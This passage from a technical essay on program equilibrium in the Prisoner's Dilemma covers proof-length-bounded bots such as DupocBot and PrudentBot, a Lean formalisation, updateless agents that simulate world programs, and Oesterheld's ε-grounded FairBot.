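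The two programs don't need the same budget. But if one budget is m and the other is much larger than 2ᵐ, the first program can't write down the second one's budget. Critch solves this by giving each program an extra allowance that depends on the length of its opponent's source code. If E(k) is proportional to k, an allowance of 7ℓ² symbols for an opponent of length ℓ meets his condition. Any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof of their opponent's cooperation within such a budget will then cooperate with each other, provided both budgets are large enough.

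The result also holds for programs that make random choices. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, that probability is at least 0.8, or 0.81 if the choices are independent.

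### Testing "if I cooperate"

DupocBot needs a proof that its opponent cooperates. CIMCIC(k), short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", needs only a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two copies of CIMCIC(k) cooperate with each other for large k. This is because a proof that both cooperate can be extended by a few symbols to prove each program's condition, and the bounded theorem applies with f(k) = k/2, which leaves room for those symbols. CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot, for the same reason.

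CIMCIC's condition is the third test in the table of modal UDT's tests, "if I cooperate, I get 2". Unlike modal UDT, CIMCIC doesn't first test whether defecting would give it 3, and it has no payoffs to compare.

Critch and colleagues also define DIMCID(k), which defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and cooperates otherwise. They said that DIMCID and CooperateBot would both cooperate, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that this is wrong. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". DIMCID searches for a proof of ¬p → q, which is logically equivalent to "p or q".

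1. If S has a short proof of p, it also has a proof of "p or q" that is only slightly longer.
2. DIMCID finds that proof and defects, so p is true.
3. S can verify steps 1 and 2, so by the bounded theorem p holds for all large k.

The argument never uses q, so with a large enough budget DIMCID defects against any given program. Against CooperateBot, it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" by first proving that it won't cooperate. An earlier agent took the five-dollar bill because of the same kind of spurious proof. CIMCIC avoids the problem in much the same way as the chicken rule, because a proof that it won't cooperate would satisfy its condition for cooperating.

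The correction also settles a match that Critch and colleagues left open. DIMCID defects against DupocBot, so DupocBot finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates. DupocBot therefore defects too, and both get 1.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Bounded Löb doesn't help with DupocBot against CupodBot, because neither outcome is self-fulfilling in the way that mutual cooperation between DupocBots is. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they noticed a gap in the symmetry argument for this. Each program's code is the other's with C and D exchanged. If that made the two play opposite moves, DupocBot would have to be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector. But C and D are not exchanged inside the proof checker. A system that represents cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, for example, may have a short proof about one move and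 no equally short proof about the other.

Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by designing a formal system in which the exchange is exact. Their S is PA with two extra constants, c_C and c_D, which stand for the two moves. One added axiom states that

(c_C = 0 and c_D = 1) or (c_C = 1 and c_D = 0).

S therefore treats the moves as two different numbers without settling which is which. The same axiom with the constants exchanged is also included, so that an exchanged proof needs no additional steps. The argument then goes as follows:

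1. Take any proof in S and exchange c_C and c_D throughout. The axioms of PA don't mention these constants, and the added axiom turns into its exchanged version. The result is a valid proof of the exchanged statement, with the same number of symbols.
2. DupocBot(k) searches for a proof of "CupodBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". Exchanging the moves and the programs gives "DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)", which is what CupodBot(k) tries to prove.
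3. The two searches therefore succeed together or fail together. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect.
4. S is sound, so DupocBot can't cooperate with a defector. Both searches fail, DupocBot defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

Step 2 requires care with the programs' names because S refers to a program by a code number, which doesn't change when the two constants are exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build both names from the smaller of the two programs' code numbers. Each name describes how to reconstruct its program using the two constants, so exchanging the constants turns one program's name into the other's.

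The outcome holds for every k, however small, and gives a payoff of 3 to DupocBot and 0 to CupodBot. The oracle versions of these programs make the same moves on the chain of worlds.

This settles the conjecture for S, but Critch and colleagues stated it for a wider class of systems. Without the exact symmetry, two other outcomes would also be consistent. If only DupocBot's search succeeded, both programs would cooperate, and if only CupodBot's succeeded, both would defect. The argument also requires programs that don't refer to payoffs, because exchanging C and D in an updateless agent's code would give an agent for a different game.

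### Proving that a search failed

In the match above, "CupodBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)" is true, and S can prove it by going through all of CupodBot's unsuccessful search. But every proof of it is longer than k symbols, since otherwise DupocBot would have found one. So a search can fail even when no proof of that failure fits within the same length limit.

Duclaux and colleagues give a simpler example called AntiBot. It searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects against its copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Finding a proof would therefore make the proved statement false, which can't happen if S is sound. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. It is then true that AntiBot defects against its copy, but every proof of this has more than k symbols.

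The number of extra symbols a proof of failure needs depends on what S can prove about its own consistency. Let Con(n) be the statement that S has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S can't prove Con(n) for every n at once. But it can prove Con(n) for each particular n, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. A proof that checks them one by one would be enormously long, but there may be shorter proofs.

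Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called CupodTrollBot, which defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot(k)'s, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot(k), the statement it tries to prove is false, so it cooperates. DupocBot(k) will cooperate too, but only if it can prove in at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

Suppose DupocBot finds a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates. If S had a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k, a few more lines would turn it into a proof that DupocBot is CupodBot, because anything follows from a contradiction. CupodTrollBot would find that proof and defect. So S can extend the proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates by a few lines to prove that there is no such contradiction. The result is a proof of Con(n) that is about n symbols long, for n slightly less than k.

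Duclaux and colleagues call the question of whether such a proof exists the "bounded consistency problem." Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, showed that a proof of Con(n) can't be shorter than n to the power ε, for some ε greater than 0. This doesn't settle the question, because the lower bound could be far below the length limit. If ε were one half, for example, a proof of Con(1,000,000) would need at least 1,000 symbols, well under a budget of a million. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, whether a proof of about n symbols exists is still open.

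If every proof of Con(n) is much longer than n, DupocBot defects against CupodTrollBot and gets a payoff of 3. If there are proofs much shorter than n, DupocBot can use one to show that CupodTrollBot's search fails, and both programs get 2. The same difficulty affects CupodBot against CIMCIC, another match from the 2022 list of open problems. That match has three possible outcomes, depending on which search failures have short enough proofs: both cooperate, both defect, or CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

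### A PrudentBot with a budget

Critch and colleagues asked whether PrudentBot has a version with a budget. Duclaux and colleagues define one that cooperates if it finds two proofs in S, each of at most k symbols:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot.

This program is easy to write, and Duclaux and colleagues count the question as answered. But PrudentBot was interesting because it both defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with FairBot and itself. For large k, the new version certainly defects against CooperateBot, but whether it cooperates with FairBot and itself depends on the bounded consistency problem.

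DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. PrudentBot(k) therefore needs a proof of that failure, and the proof has to fit within its own budget of k symbols. It faces the same problem with its copy. These are PrudentBot's payoffs for large k:

| Opponent | If the proof that a search fails is too long | If it fits within k symbols |
|---|---|---|
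| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| DupocBot | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 2 |
| CIMCIC | 1 | 2 |
| CupodBot | 3 | 1 |

CooperateBot has the same result in both columns because it never defects, so S has no proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. In the last row, CupodBot benefits from a short proof because it can then prove that PrudentBot defects.

The original PrudentBot avoided this difficulty by using PA+1 for its DefectBot test. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. That is true in their framework, where every program searches for proofs in S, but a designer could also let PrudentBot use S+1, which is S plus the axiom that S is consistent. The following new, unpublished argument suggests that this restores cooperation. Suppose PrudentBot(k) uses S for the cooperation test and S+1 for the DefectBot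 test, with a budget of k symbols for each.

1. S proves that DefectBot defects. If DupocBot(k) ever found a proof that DefectBot cooperates, S would be inconsistent. S+1 rules this out for all k in a single proof of fixed length.
2. Applying that proof to a particular k adds only some multiple of lg k symbols. For large k, PrudentBot therefore finds a proof that DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot, and S can verify that it does.
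3. That leaves the cooperation test. PrudentBot and DupocBot now each cooperate if they find a proof that the other does, so by bounded Löb both cooperate.

The same argument works for two copies of this PrudentBot, because each defects against DefectBot when its cooperation test fails. If S is sound, so is S+1, so PrudentBot still cannot be exploited. The bounded consistency problem would therefore matter only for a PrudentBot that uses S for both tests.

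In 2016, Critch thought it inevitable that the other modal agents would have versions with a limit on proof length, and that perhaps every theorem of provability logic would too. By 2022, however, Critch and colleagues called it unclear whether existing results in logic were enough for all the modal agents. They asked for a version of provability logic that keeps track of proof lengths. The original logic treats every □ alike, so it cannot express that one proof is too long for another program to find. This matters for a program like PrudentBot, but not for two DupocBots, whose cooperation depends only on successful searches.

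### Proofs checked by computer

These arguments are easy to get wrong by hand, as DIMCID shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote theirs in Lean 4, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The closest earlier work is a 2026 Lean library by A. M. Berns, which covers the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues but has no limits on proof length.

Duclaux and colleagues' formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it over about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and stated the main theorems. The kernel checks the proofs, so it doesn't matter who wrote them. But it doesn't check whether a definition means what its author intended, so readers still have to check the ten definitions that all the results depend on, and trust the existing logic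 library that the project builds on. The project determines the outcome of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. For the other nine it proves what the outcome would be in each case, without assuming an answer to the consistency problem.

The formalisation also replaces one of Critch's assumptions with a theorem. Critch and colleagues assumed that E(k) is proportional to k, so that reasoning about a proof takes only a constant multiple of its length. For S, Duclaux and colleagues prove the weaker result that E(k) is bounded by a polynomial of degree 16. This result takes up 96,000 of the 159,000 lines. The weaker bound is enough because proving bounded Löb only requires reasoning about proofs that are very short compared with k.

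The bound is less helpful for finding how large k has to be. If we take it to be exactly the 16th power and ignore constants, a proof of lg k symbols becomes one of up to (lg k)¹⁶ symbols, which stays below k only once k is above about 2¹⁰⁹, or more than 10³². Two DupocBots may well cooperate at a far smaller k, but this bound doesn't prove that they do.

Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem. He asks for a bound with explicit constants in one standard proof system. He suggests starting with a weak system and two particular programs, then recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

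Knowing the threshold wouldn't make the search practical. Critch and colleagues' programs try every string in alphabetical order, and with an alphabet of ten symbols there are 10ᵏ strings of length k. But the theorem doesn't depend on this order. If both programs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would find it at once. Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two DupocBots to mutual cooperation if the bots used a proof assistant's methods for guiding the search. The Lean project doesn't test this conjecture, because it proves what the programs would do without running them.

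## An updateless agent that runs the world instead of proving things about it

Modal UDT learns what follows from an action by finding a proof. An agent could instead run a copy of the world program with that action and look at the result. Dai's original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, comes close to this. Its algorithm finds every place where the world program calls it with its current input, and chooses one output for all of them. With a list of those places, the agent can fill in each possible output, run the program and compare the payoffs.

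To handle more than one input, it has to compare whole policies:

```
for each policy p:
    W = the world program U, except that wherever U
        would run A on an input x, it uses p(x) instead
    value[p] = the payoff from running W
best = the policy with the highest value
       (in a tie, the first on the list)
return best(the current input)
```

If U involves chance, value[p] is the average payoff.

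In Newcomb's problem, U runs A once to predict its choice and once to carry the choice out. A receives no input, so a policy is just an action. W pays $1,000,000 with "take one box" in both places and $1,000 with "take both boxes" in both, so A takes one box.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, U also runs A twice, each time on A's own source code. Both runs have the same input, so they give the same output. W gives 2 with C in both places and 1 with D in both places, so A cooperates.

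### What the agent avoids and what it needs

This agent never supposes anything false about itself. W is a different program from U, and running it can't lead to a contradiction. In the 5-and-10 problem, W returns 10 when the output is "take the ten", so a spurious proof that the ten is worth nothing can't arise. The agent doesn't need a chicken rule or a special search order, but it works only if every W halts.

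If every W stops and there are finitely many policies, two guarantees follow directly from the pseudocode:

- A gets the payoff it calculated for its chosen policy. A really does follow that policy, so using the policy's outputs in place of A's runs changes nothing.
- Suppose U's payoff depends on the program in A's place only through the runs that A replaces. Then no other program would do better there, because any other program also follows some policy, and A has already tried that policy.

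The condition in the second guarantee is strong because it treats the world as a function with a slot for the agent's output. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, says that such an environment is not of type "function". A world program can contain a computation that looks nothing like A but always gives the same output.

### A rewritten copy

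*Controlling Constant Programs* gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs a program called agent2, which returns the same output as the agent but has different code. A commenter asked what was wrong with replacing calls to the agent with each action in turn and running the result, and Nesov referred him to this example. An agent that does this replaces the call to itself but not the call to agent2, so the prediction is the same in both trials. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, whatever the prediction is. The agent takes both, so agent2 also returns "both", and the second box is empty.

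Nesov calls the underlying mistake "explicit dependence bias", which means considering only the places where the problem statement explicitly uses the agent's action. His remedy is to work out from scratch what depends on the agent.

The same failure occurs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let B be A with its variables renamed. When A tests an action, it runs B, and B tests each of its own two actions. Whenever B needs A's action, it gets the one A is testing.

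| Action A is trying | B's payoff from C | B's payoff from D | B's move | Payoff A records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 3 | D | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | D | 1 |

A therefore defects. B goes through the same steps and defects too, so each gets 1, although two copies with the same variable names would each have got 2.

The recorded payoff of 1 for defecting is correct, as the first guarantee requires, but the 0 for cooperating is wrong, because B would also have returned C if A's algorithm had. Spurious proofs mislead an agent in much the same way, by giving the wrong payoff for an action it doesn't take.

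A could remove spaces and standardise variable names before looking for copies, but no list of such tricks would catch every copy. *Decision Theories* notes that no program can correctly deduce the output of every other program. A related result, Rice's theorem, rules out a general test for whether a program computes the same function as A.

### Drawing a graph or searching for a proof

Soares and Fallenstein compare two ways of formalising UDT. One of them, a close relative of substitution, starts from the causal graphs that causal decision theory uses, where an arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. To evaluate an action, a causal agent sets the node for its own action and cuts the arrows leading into it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, no arrow connects the two players' actions. If the copy cooperates with probability p, the agent expects 2p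 from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of UDT, also works by surgery on a graph. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* claims that this surgery solves 95% of the Newcomb-like problems in the literature if the graph is set up correctly. In Soares and Fallenstein's version for UDT, the graph has an extra node for the algorithm A, with arrows to both players' actions. Setting that node to C sets both actions to C, for a payoff of 2, while setting it to D gives 1.

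This is the right answer, but someone has to supply the graph. Soares and Fallenstein ask how the agent would recognise its own algorithm in a foreign programming language or in deliberately obscured code. Even a reliable detector of exact copies wouldn't be enough. They describe an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the correct graph, cooperating is worth 1.6 on average and defecting 1.4. If the opponent runs A and then draws a random number, A can also get these figures by substitution. But an opponent might instead act on a rough model of A, without containing A. Then there is no run of A to replace, and there is no known rule for how a change at A's node should affect the opponent's node.

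Their other formalisation is proof-based UDT, which modal UDT expresses in provability logic. A proof about the payoff covers all the agent's copies, so the agent doesn't have to locate them. But this agent has trouble with chance because it looks for a proof of one definite outcome. An agent that runs the world can average over the possible outcomes. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that either approach is finished, and they leave open whether a satisfactory general method exists.

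### Finding the copies by proof, then running the world

An agent could combine the two methods by using proofs only to find its copies. The following argument, which is new and unpublished, shows how such an agent would play the Prisoner's Dilemma if it had a provability oracle.

If PA proves that A and its opponent B make the same move in this match, A replaces both moves together, compares the payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Otherwise it replaces only its own move and defects, since defecting is better against any fixed move by B. Let p be "A cooperates" and q be "B cooperates". A's rule is then p ↔ □(p ↔ q).

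1. Suppose PA proves q. Then PA also proves that p ↔ q is equivalent to p, so A's rule becomes p ↔ □p. By Löb's theorem PA proves p, and A cooperates.
2. Conversely, suppose A cooperates. Then PA proves p ↔ q. It can verify that this proof exists, so it proves p, and therefore q.

A has payoffs and a world program, but it still ends up with FairBot's rule, cooperating exactly when PA proves that B cooperates. It gets 2 against a rewritten copy and 2 against FairBot, which modal UDT never does.

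A also gets only 2 against CooperateBot, when it could get 3 by defecting. A proof that the two moves are equal would make them equal, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and A treats CooperateBot as a copy of itself. Spurious proofs no longer affect how A compares payoffs, but they still affect how it searches for copies.

A stricter test would require PA to prove that the two programs make the same move against *every* opponent. A rewritten copy still passes, again by Löb's theorem. CooperateBot fails because A defects against DefectBot and CooperateBot doesn't. FairBot also fails, because it cooperates with CooperateBot, while A defects against CooperateBot under this test. With the stricter test, A therefore gets 3 against CooperateBot and 1 against FairBot.

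### When the opponent runs the agent

In the match between A and B, every trial ended because A replaced its own runs even when B started them. A commenter under the second part of *Decision Theories* proposed doing the same in Newcomb's problem by also substituting an output for the agent's code inside the predictor. This substitution also works against M, the program that runs its opponent and copies the result. A's trials give 2 for C and 1 for D. In the real match, M runs A, A's two trials end, and both cooperate.

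If A replaced only the runs that U itself starts, B would actually run A. That copy of A would begin its own trials and run B, which would run A again, and the regress would return. The regress also returns if an opponent translates A into another language before running it, because A doesn't recognise the translation. As with M, a step limit would stop the regress but lead to defection, while a small chance of acting without simulating can avoid both the regress and defection.

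Oesterheld told Filan about games in which programs can run each other but not read each other's code. In such a game, the question "What would the opponent do if all its calls to A returned D?" has a clear meaning. The opponent can't read A's code, so it can't translate that code and run a hidden simulation of A. Rewritten copies are still a problem, because two people can write the same algorithm in different code.

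When programs can read each other, an opponent may also study A's code without running it. The agent can then replace the code that the opponent reads. For each action, an early agent in *Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory* works out what the opponent would do if it faced a simple program that always takes that action. It then takes the action that gave the best result. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the second box for a program that always takes one box, so the agent takes one box.

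This early agent has two problems. A predictor might understand the simple programs but not the more complicated agent that imitates them. The agent then takes one box and finds it empty. The agent also defects against itself. Each copy defects against both CooperateBot and DefectBot, so the other copy calculates that it would get 0 by imitating CooperateBot and 1 by imitating DefectBot, and it defects.

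The post's improved agent also imitates programs that respond to a prediction of the opponent's move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there are four such programs: always cooperate, always defect, copy the predicted move, and do the opposite. Before imitating the best one, the agent checks that the opponent will treat it as it would treat that program. Two of these agents both choose to copy the predicted move, and they cooperate. But the argument that they pass each other's checks uses Löb's theorem, so the agent is searching for proofs again. According to the post, its main result is flawed as written, though its author later found a fix.

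A commenter there made the more basic objection that the method starts from a world somebody has already divided into the agent, other agents and "dumb matter", and the real world doesn't come with those divisions.

### An agent that may be inside a simulation

In Newcomb's problem, A can't tell whether it is running as the prediction or as the real choice, because its input is the same in both cases. A deterministic program provably returns the same output for the same input, so A can't take one box in the prediction and both boxes afterwards. The updateless argument adds the claim that A should judge its output by what it brings about through both runs. The run inside the predictor wins no money, but it determines what is in the second box.

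The argument depends on the simulation giving A the same input as the match. In the match, A's input is the code of its opponent B, so B predicts A's move by running A on that code. If the simulated input contained a mark that the real input lacked, A could cooperate when the mark was present and defect otherwise.

Different inputs can even prevent cooperation between exact copies. A commenter under *Controlling Constant Programs* suggested giving each player an input that says which player it is. Suppose A learns whether it is Row or Column before it moves. It then has four policies:

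| Move as Row | Move as Column | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | D | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| D | C | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If A reads its input and then maximises that player's payoff, Row picks the policy in the third line and Column picks the one in the second, so both defect. Each calculated a payoff of 3 by assuming that both copies follow the same policy, but they follow different ones and each gets 1. If A instead chooses a policy before reading its input, weighting the two positions equally, it picks the first line and both copies get 2.

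This requires A to value the payoff of whichever player it turns out to be. A program that values only Row's payoff has no reason to take the average. Nesov replied to the commenter that using one program for different players didn't seem natural, which is a fair point when the players have different aims.

### Whether to cooperate with CooperateBot

PrudentBot's designers treat defecting against CooperateBot as a sign of good play. Oesterheld gave Filan a reason to cooperate with it instead. In the example, a player chooses at random from a list of programs. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level cooperates if its opponent cooperates with the program one level below. If your program faces CooperateBot, it may be inside a simulation that the level-1 program is running.

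Oesterheld gave no probabilities, but we can work out when his point holds. With our payoffs, cooperating with one level loses 1 in that match but gains 2 in the match with the next level up, whose program then cooperates. So cooperating with a level is worthwhile if the next level is more than half as likely as that one. Suppose the player submits level 0 with probability 10%, and each higher level is 90% as likely as the one below it. A program that cooperates with every level gets 2. DefectBot gets 3 from level 0 and 1 from every other level, an average of 1.2.

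If both players draw from this list, every simulation eventually reaches a CooperateBot, so both always cooperate. No other program scores more than 2 against the list, so this is an equilibrium. If the list stopped at some highest level, a program could do better by defecting against only that level.

For a given list, cooperating with CooperateBot is provably the best policy. The pseudocode's answer depends on the world program U. A finds that defecting yields 3 if U contains only the match with CooperateBot, but it cooperates if U also contains the random draw from the list. The claim that an agent facing CooperateBot should expect it to have been drawn from such a list remains informal.

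Filan objected that most things in the world aren't agents. Oesterheld had already granted that nobody wants to cooperate with a rock that happens to say "cooperate". Filan expected to make a lot of bad decisions if he had to ask what his water bottle might have been under different physics, and how that other thing would have treated him. Oesterheld answered that what matters is whether you have reason to think somebody is simulating your behaviour towards the bottle and will act on the result. Filan pointed out that people did design the bottle by thinking about how others would use it.

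The calculation for the list suggests that cooperating with an apparent CooperateBot is better than defecting if opponents who will reward you for it are more than half as common as real CooperateBots. Such opponents are far too rare when the apparent CooperateBot is a rock or a water bottle, and probably too rare in programming tournaments as well. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of tournament entries don't work, while very few check how you treat CooperateBot. If all the broken entries always cooperated, more than 15% of entries would have to make this check for cooperating to be better. He would judge differently if he knew that the opponent's author had published on program equilibrium.

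A program could therefore first check whether a strategic author wrote its opponent. Filan worried that different programs would check this in different ways and that one would get it wrong. The check also makes a program longer and harder to prove things about, which matters if its opponents need a proof before they cooperate.

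## A FairBot that simulates its opponent

The program M, which runs its opponent and copies the result, works well if only one player uses it. Caspar Oesterheld told Filan that if one player submitted M first and the other then wrote a program in reply, the second player would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The infinite regress starts when both players submit M.

Oesterheld stops the regress with one extra line. His program, ε-grounded FairBot, follows this rule against an opponent X, where ε is a small probability such as 0.01:

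1. With probability ε, return C without running X.
2. Otherwise, run X on this program's own source code and return whatever X returns.

Each run has to make a new random draw. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) treats the randomness as an endless string of random bits given to the program as input. If ε is 1/128, for example, the program cooperates when the first seven bits are all 0. If every nested run read the same string from the start, they would all get the same seven bits. If the first run didn't stop, none would, so the regress would usually never end.

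### Why two copies stop and cooperate

When two copies play each other, the first stops at once with probability ε and otherwise runs the second, which follows the same rule and may run the first again, and so on. The probability that none of the first n runs stops at once is (1−ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the computation ends with probability 1.

To find out what the copies play, let p be the probability that the first returns C, and q the probability that the second does:

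- p = ε + (1−ε)q
- q = ε + (1−ε)p

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives p − q = −(1−ε)(p − q), which is possible only if p = q. The first equation then becomes p = ε + (1−ε)p, so εp = ε and p = 1. Both copies cooperate with certainty and get 2 each.

We can also see this from the code, which doesn't contain D. The program defects only when it copies a D from its opponent, and here its opponent is the same program. The innermost run returns C, and every other run copies that C.

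If ε is 0, the program is M, and the equations reduce to p = q, which does not determine the outcome. The extra line both stops the regress and determines the outcome. If it returned D instead of C, the equations would be p = (1−ε)q and q = (1−ε)p, and both copies would defect. Proof-based FairBot, by contrast, cooperates with its copy even though it defects by default.

The two programs don't need to use the same ε. With values ε₁ and ε₂, the chances of defection satisfy 1−p = (1−ε₁)(1−q) and 1−q = (1−ε₂)(1−p). If either value is above 0, the only solution is p = q = 1. So ε-grounded FairBot cooperates even with M, because it ends the regress for both programs.

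Howard's version of M defects if its simulation takes too long. If it cooperated when time ran out, it would also cooperate with its copy, but a DefectBot could then waste time until the simulation reached its limit and get a payoff of 3. No opponent can influence when the random line takes effect.

### What opponents can get

In our game, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 2. A player who cooperates with probability x against an opponent who cooperates with probability y therefore gets 1 − x + 2y on average.

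ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only with probability ε. FairBot gets 1−ε, and DefectBot gets 1+2ε. When ε is 0.01, those payoffs are 0.99 and 1.02. CliqueBot also defects, so it gets the same as DefectBot. Against CooperateBot, ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates and gets 2, which is a flaw only if exploiting CooperateBot is the better policy.

Unlike M, FairBot can also play an opponent that runs it and does the opposite. FairBot then cooperates with probability p = ε + (1−ε)(1−p), so p = 1/(2−ε). When ε is small, each program cooperates about half the time and gets about 1.5.

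Now take any opponent, and let p be the probability that it cooperates when it reads ε-grounded FairBot's code. FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1−ε)p, and the opponent gets

1 − p + 2(ε + (1−ε)p) = 1 + 2ε + p(1−2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, this payoff increases with p, so the best reply is to always cooperate, which gets 2. At 1/2, every reply gets 2. Above 1/2, DefectBot gets more than 2 because FairBot cooperates so often without simulating. Two copies of FairBot therefore form a program equilibrium when 0 < ε ≤ 1/2.

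Oesterheld's limit is 2/3 because he uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3. In general, if cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the opponent's by b, then (1−ε)b has to be at least c.

This calculation uses a single p for the opponent's move in the simulation and in the match. That is correct if the opponent can't tell the two apart, since it receives the same code both times. But if it could inspect the computer's memory and see that another program had called it, it could cooperate in the simulation, defect in the match, and get 3, so whoever runs the game has to hide that information.

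FairBot still cooperates most of the time with an opponent that occasionally defects. If the opponent cooperates 95% of the time, FairBot cooperates about 95% of the time too, and each gets about 1.95. Oesterheld told Filan that it is unclear how much a program should punish an opponent for defecting 5% more often, and that the answer probably depends on the game. Here, an opponent that defects 5% of the time loses about 0.05, so defecting is unprofitable.

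ε-grounded FairBot is not strictly unexploitable. It can cooperate with a defector in more than a fraction ε of matches because the simulated move and the real move are separate random draws. Against an opponent that tosses a fair coin, FairBot cooperates while the opponent defects in about a quarter of matches. But the reverse happens about as often. FairBot's average payoff is 1 − ε + p(1+ε), which is never below 1−ε, so it falls short of the 1 that a player can guarantee by defecting by at most ε.

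### Turning repeated-game strategies into programs

ε-grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. For the program, the random line corresponds to the first round, when there is nothing to copy, and the simulation corresponds to the previous round.

Oesterheld generalises this to other strategies and other two-player games. Let π be a strategy that consists of an opening move and a rule for responding to the opponent's last move. The rule may be random, but it can't use any other information. The corresponding program, ε-grounded πBot, does the following:

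1. With probability ε, make π's opening move.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent on this program's own source code and respond to the result as π would.

Oesterheld proved that such programs inherit properties of the strategies they are based on. Comparing the program game with a repeated game shows why. The repeated game ends after each round with probability ε, and only the last round's payoff counts. The expected payoff is the same as if every round counted and the total were multiplied by ε. Suppose a program X cooperates with probability y when it reads πBot's code, and suppose π plays the repeated game against an opponent who independently cooperates with probability y in each round.

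- With probability ε, the repeated game ends after one round. π makes its opening move against a new draw, and πBot does the same when it doesn't simulate.
- Otherwise, π responds to the draw from the second-to-last round and faces a new draw in the last round. Similarly, πBot responds to X's draw in the simulation and faces a new draw in the match.

So both players have the same average payoffs in the two games. No program can get more against πBot than the best repeated-game strategy gets against π, or outscore πBot by more than a strategy can outscore π. For example, if a player always defects against tit for tat, the defector gets 3 and tit for tat gets 0 in the first round, and both get 1 in every later round. The first round is the last with probability ε, so the average difference is 3ε. DefectBot outscores ε-grounded FairBot by the same amount.

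If two strategies are an equilibrium of the repeated game, their πBots with the same ε are also an equilibrium, so neither player can do better by switching to another program. When these πBots play each other, the number of nested simulations has the same distribution as the number of rounds before the last one. Each program therefore cooperates with the same probability as its strategy does in the last round. With our payoffs, the two programs' probabilities of cooperating determine each player's average payoff. Tit for tat is an equilibrium when the repeated game continues with probability at least 1/2, which means ε ≤ 1/2.

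The two games can still produce different combinations of moves. Suppose one player uses tit for tat and the other uses a version that opens with D. In the repeated game, exactly one of them cooperates in each round. In the program game, each program runs its own chain of simulations, so both cooperate in about a quarter of matches. Each player averages about 1.5 in either game, so choosing different opening moves loses them about a quarter of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

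In some games, players can cooperate to different degrees. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a program could then be slightly more cooperative than its opponent, so that two such programs gradually reach a good outcome. Suppose each player contributes between 0 and 10 units to a common project. The program opens with 0 and then contributes one unit more than its opponent last did, up to 10. With ε = 0.01, it contributes all 10 units against a copy of itself whenever there are at least ten nested simulations, which happens about 90% of the time.

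Filan pointed out that a program could respond to an uncooperative opponent either by punishing it or by choosing the move that is safest for itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting does both, but in other games these can be different moves. Oesterheld expected that punishment alone would be enough to work out which equilibria are possible, though a robust program might sometimes be slightly more generous.

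### What a single simulated move can't show

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that these programs support fewer equilibria than Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows. In one of his equilibria for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates 60% of the time, with payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4. The following new, unpublished calculation shows that the first player can't use an ε-grounded πBot to support this outcome.

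Let a be the probability that the first player's program cooperates after simulating a C, and b the probability that it cooperates after simulating a D.

1. In equilibrium, the second player must not gain by cooperating either more or less than 60% of the time.
2. Cooperating one percentage point more often costs the second player 0.01. It also raises the first player's rate of cooperation by (1−ε)(a−b) percentage points, and each of those is worth 0.02 to the second player. The cost and benefit balance only if (1−ε)(a−b) = 1/2.
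3. The second player defects in 40% of simulations. This lowers the first player's rate of cooperation by 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2, so the first player cooperates at most 80% of the time.

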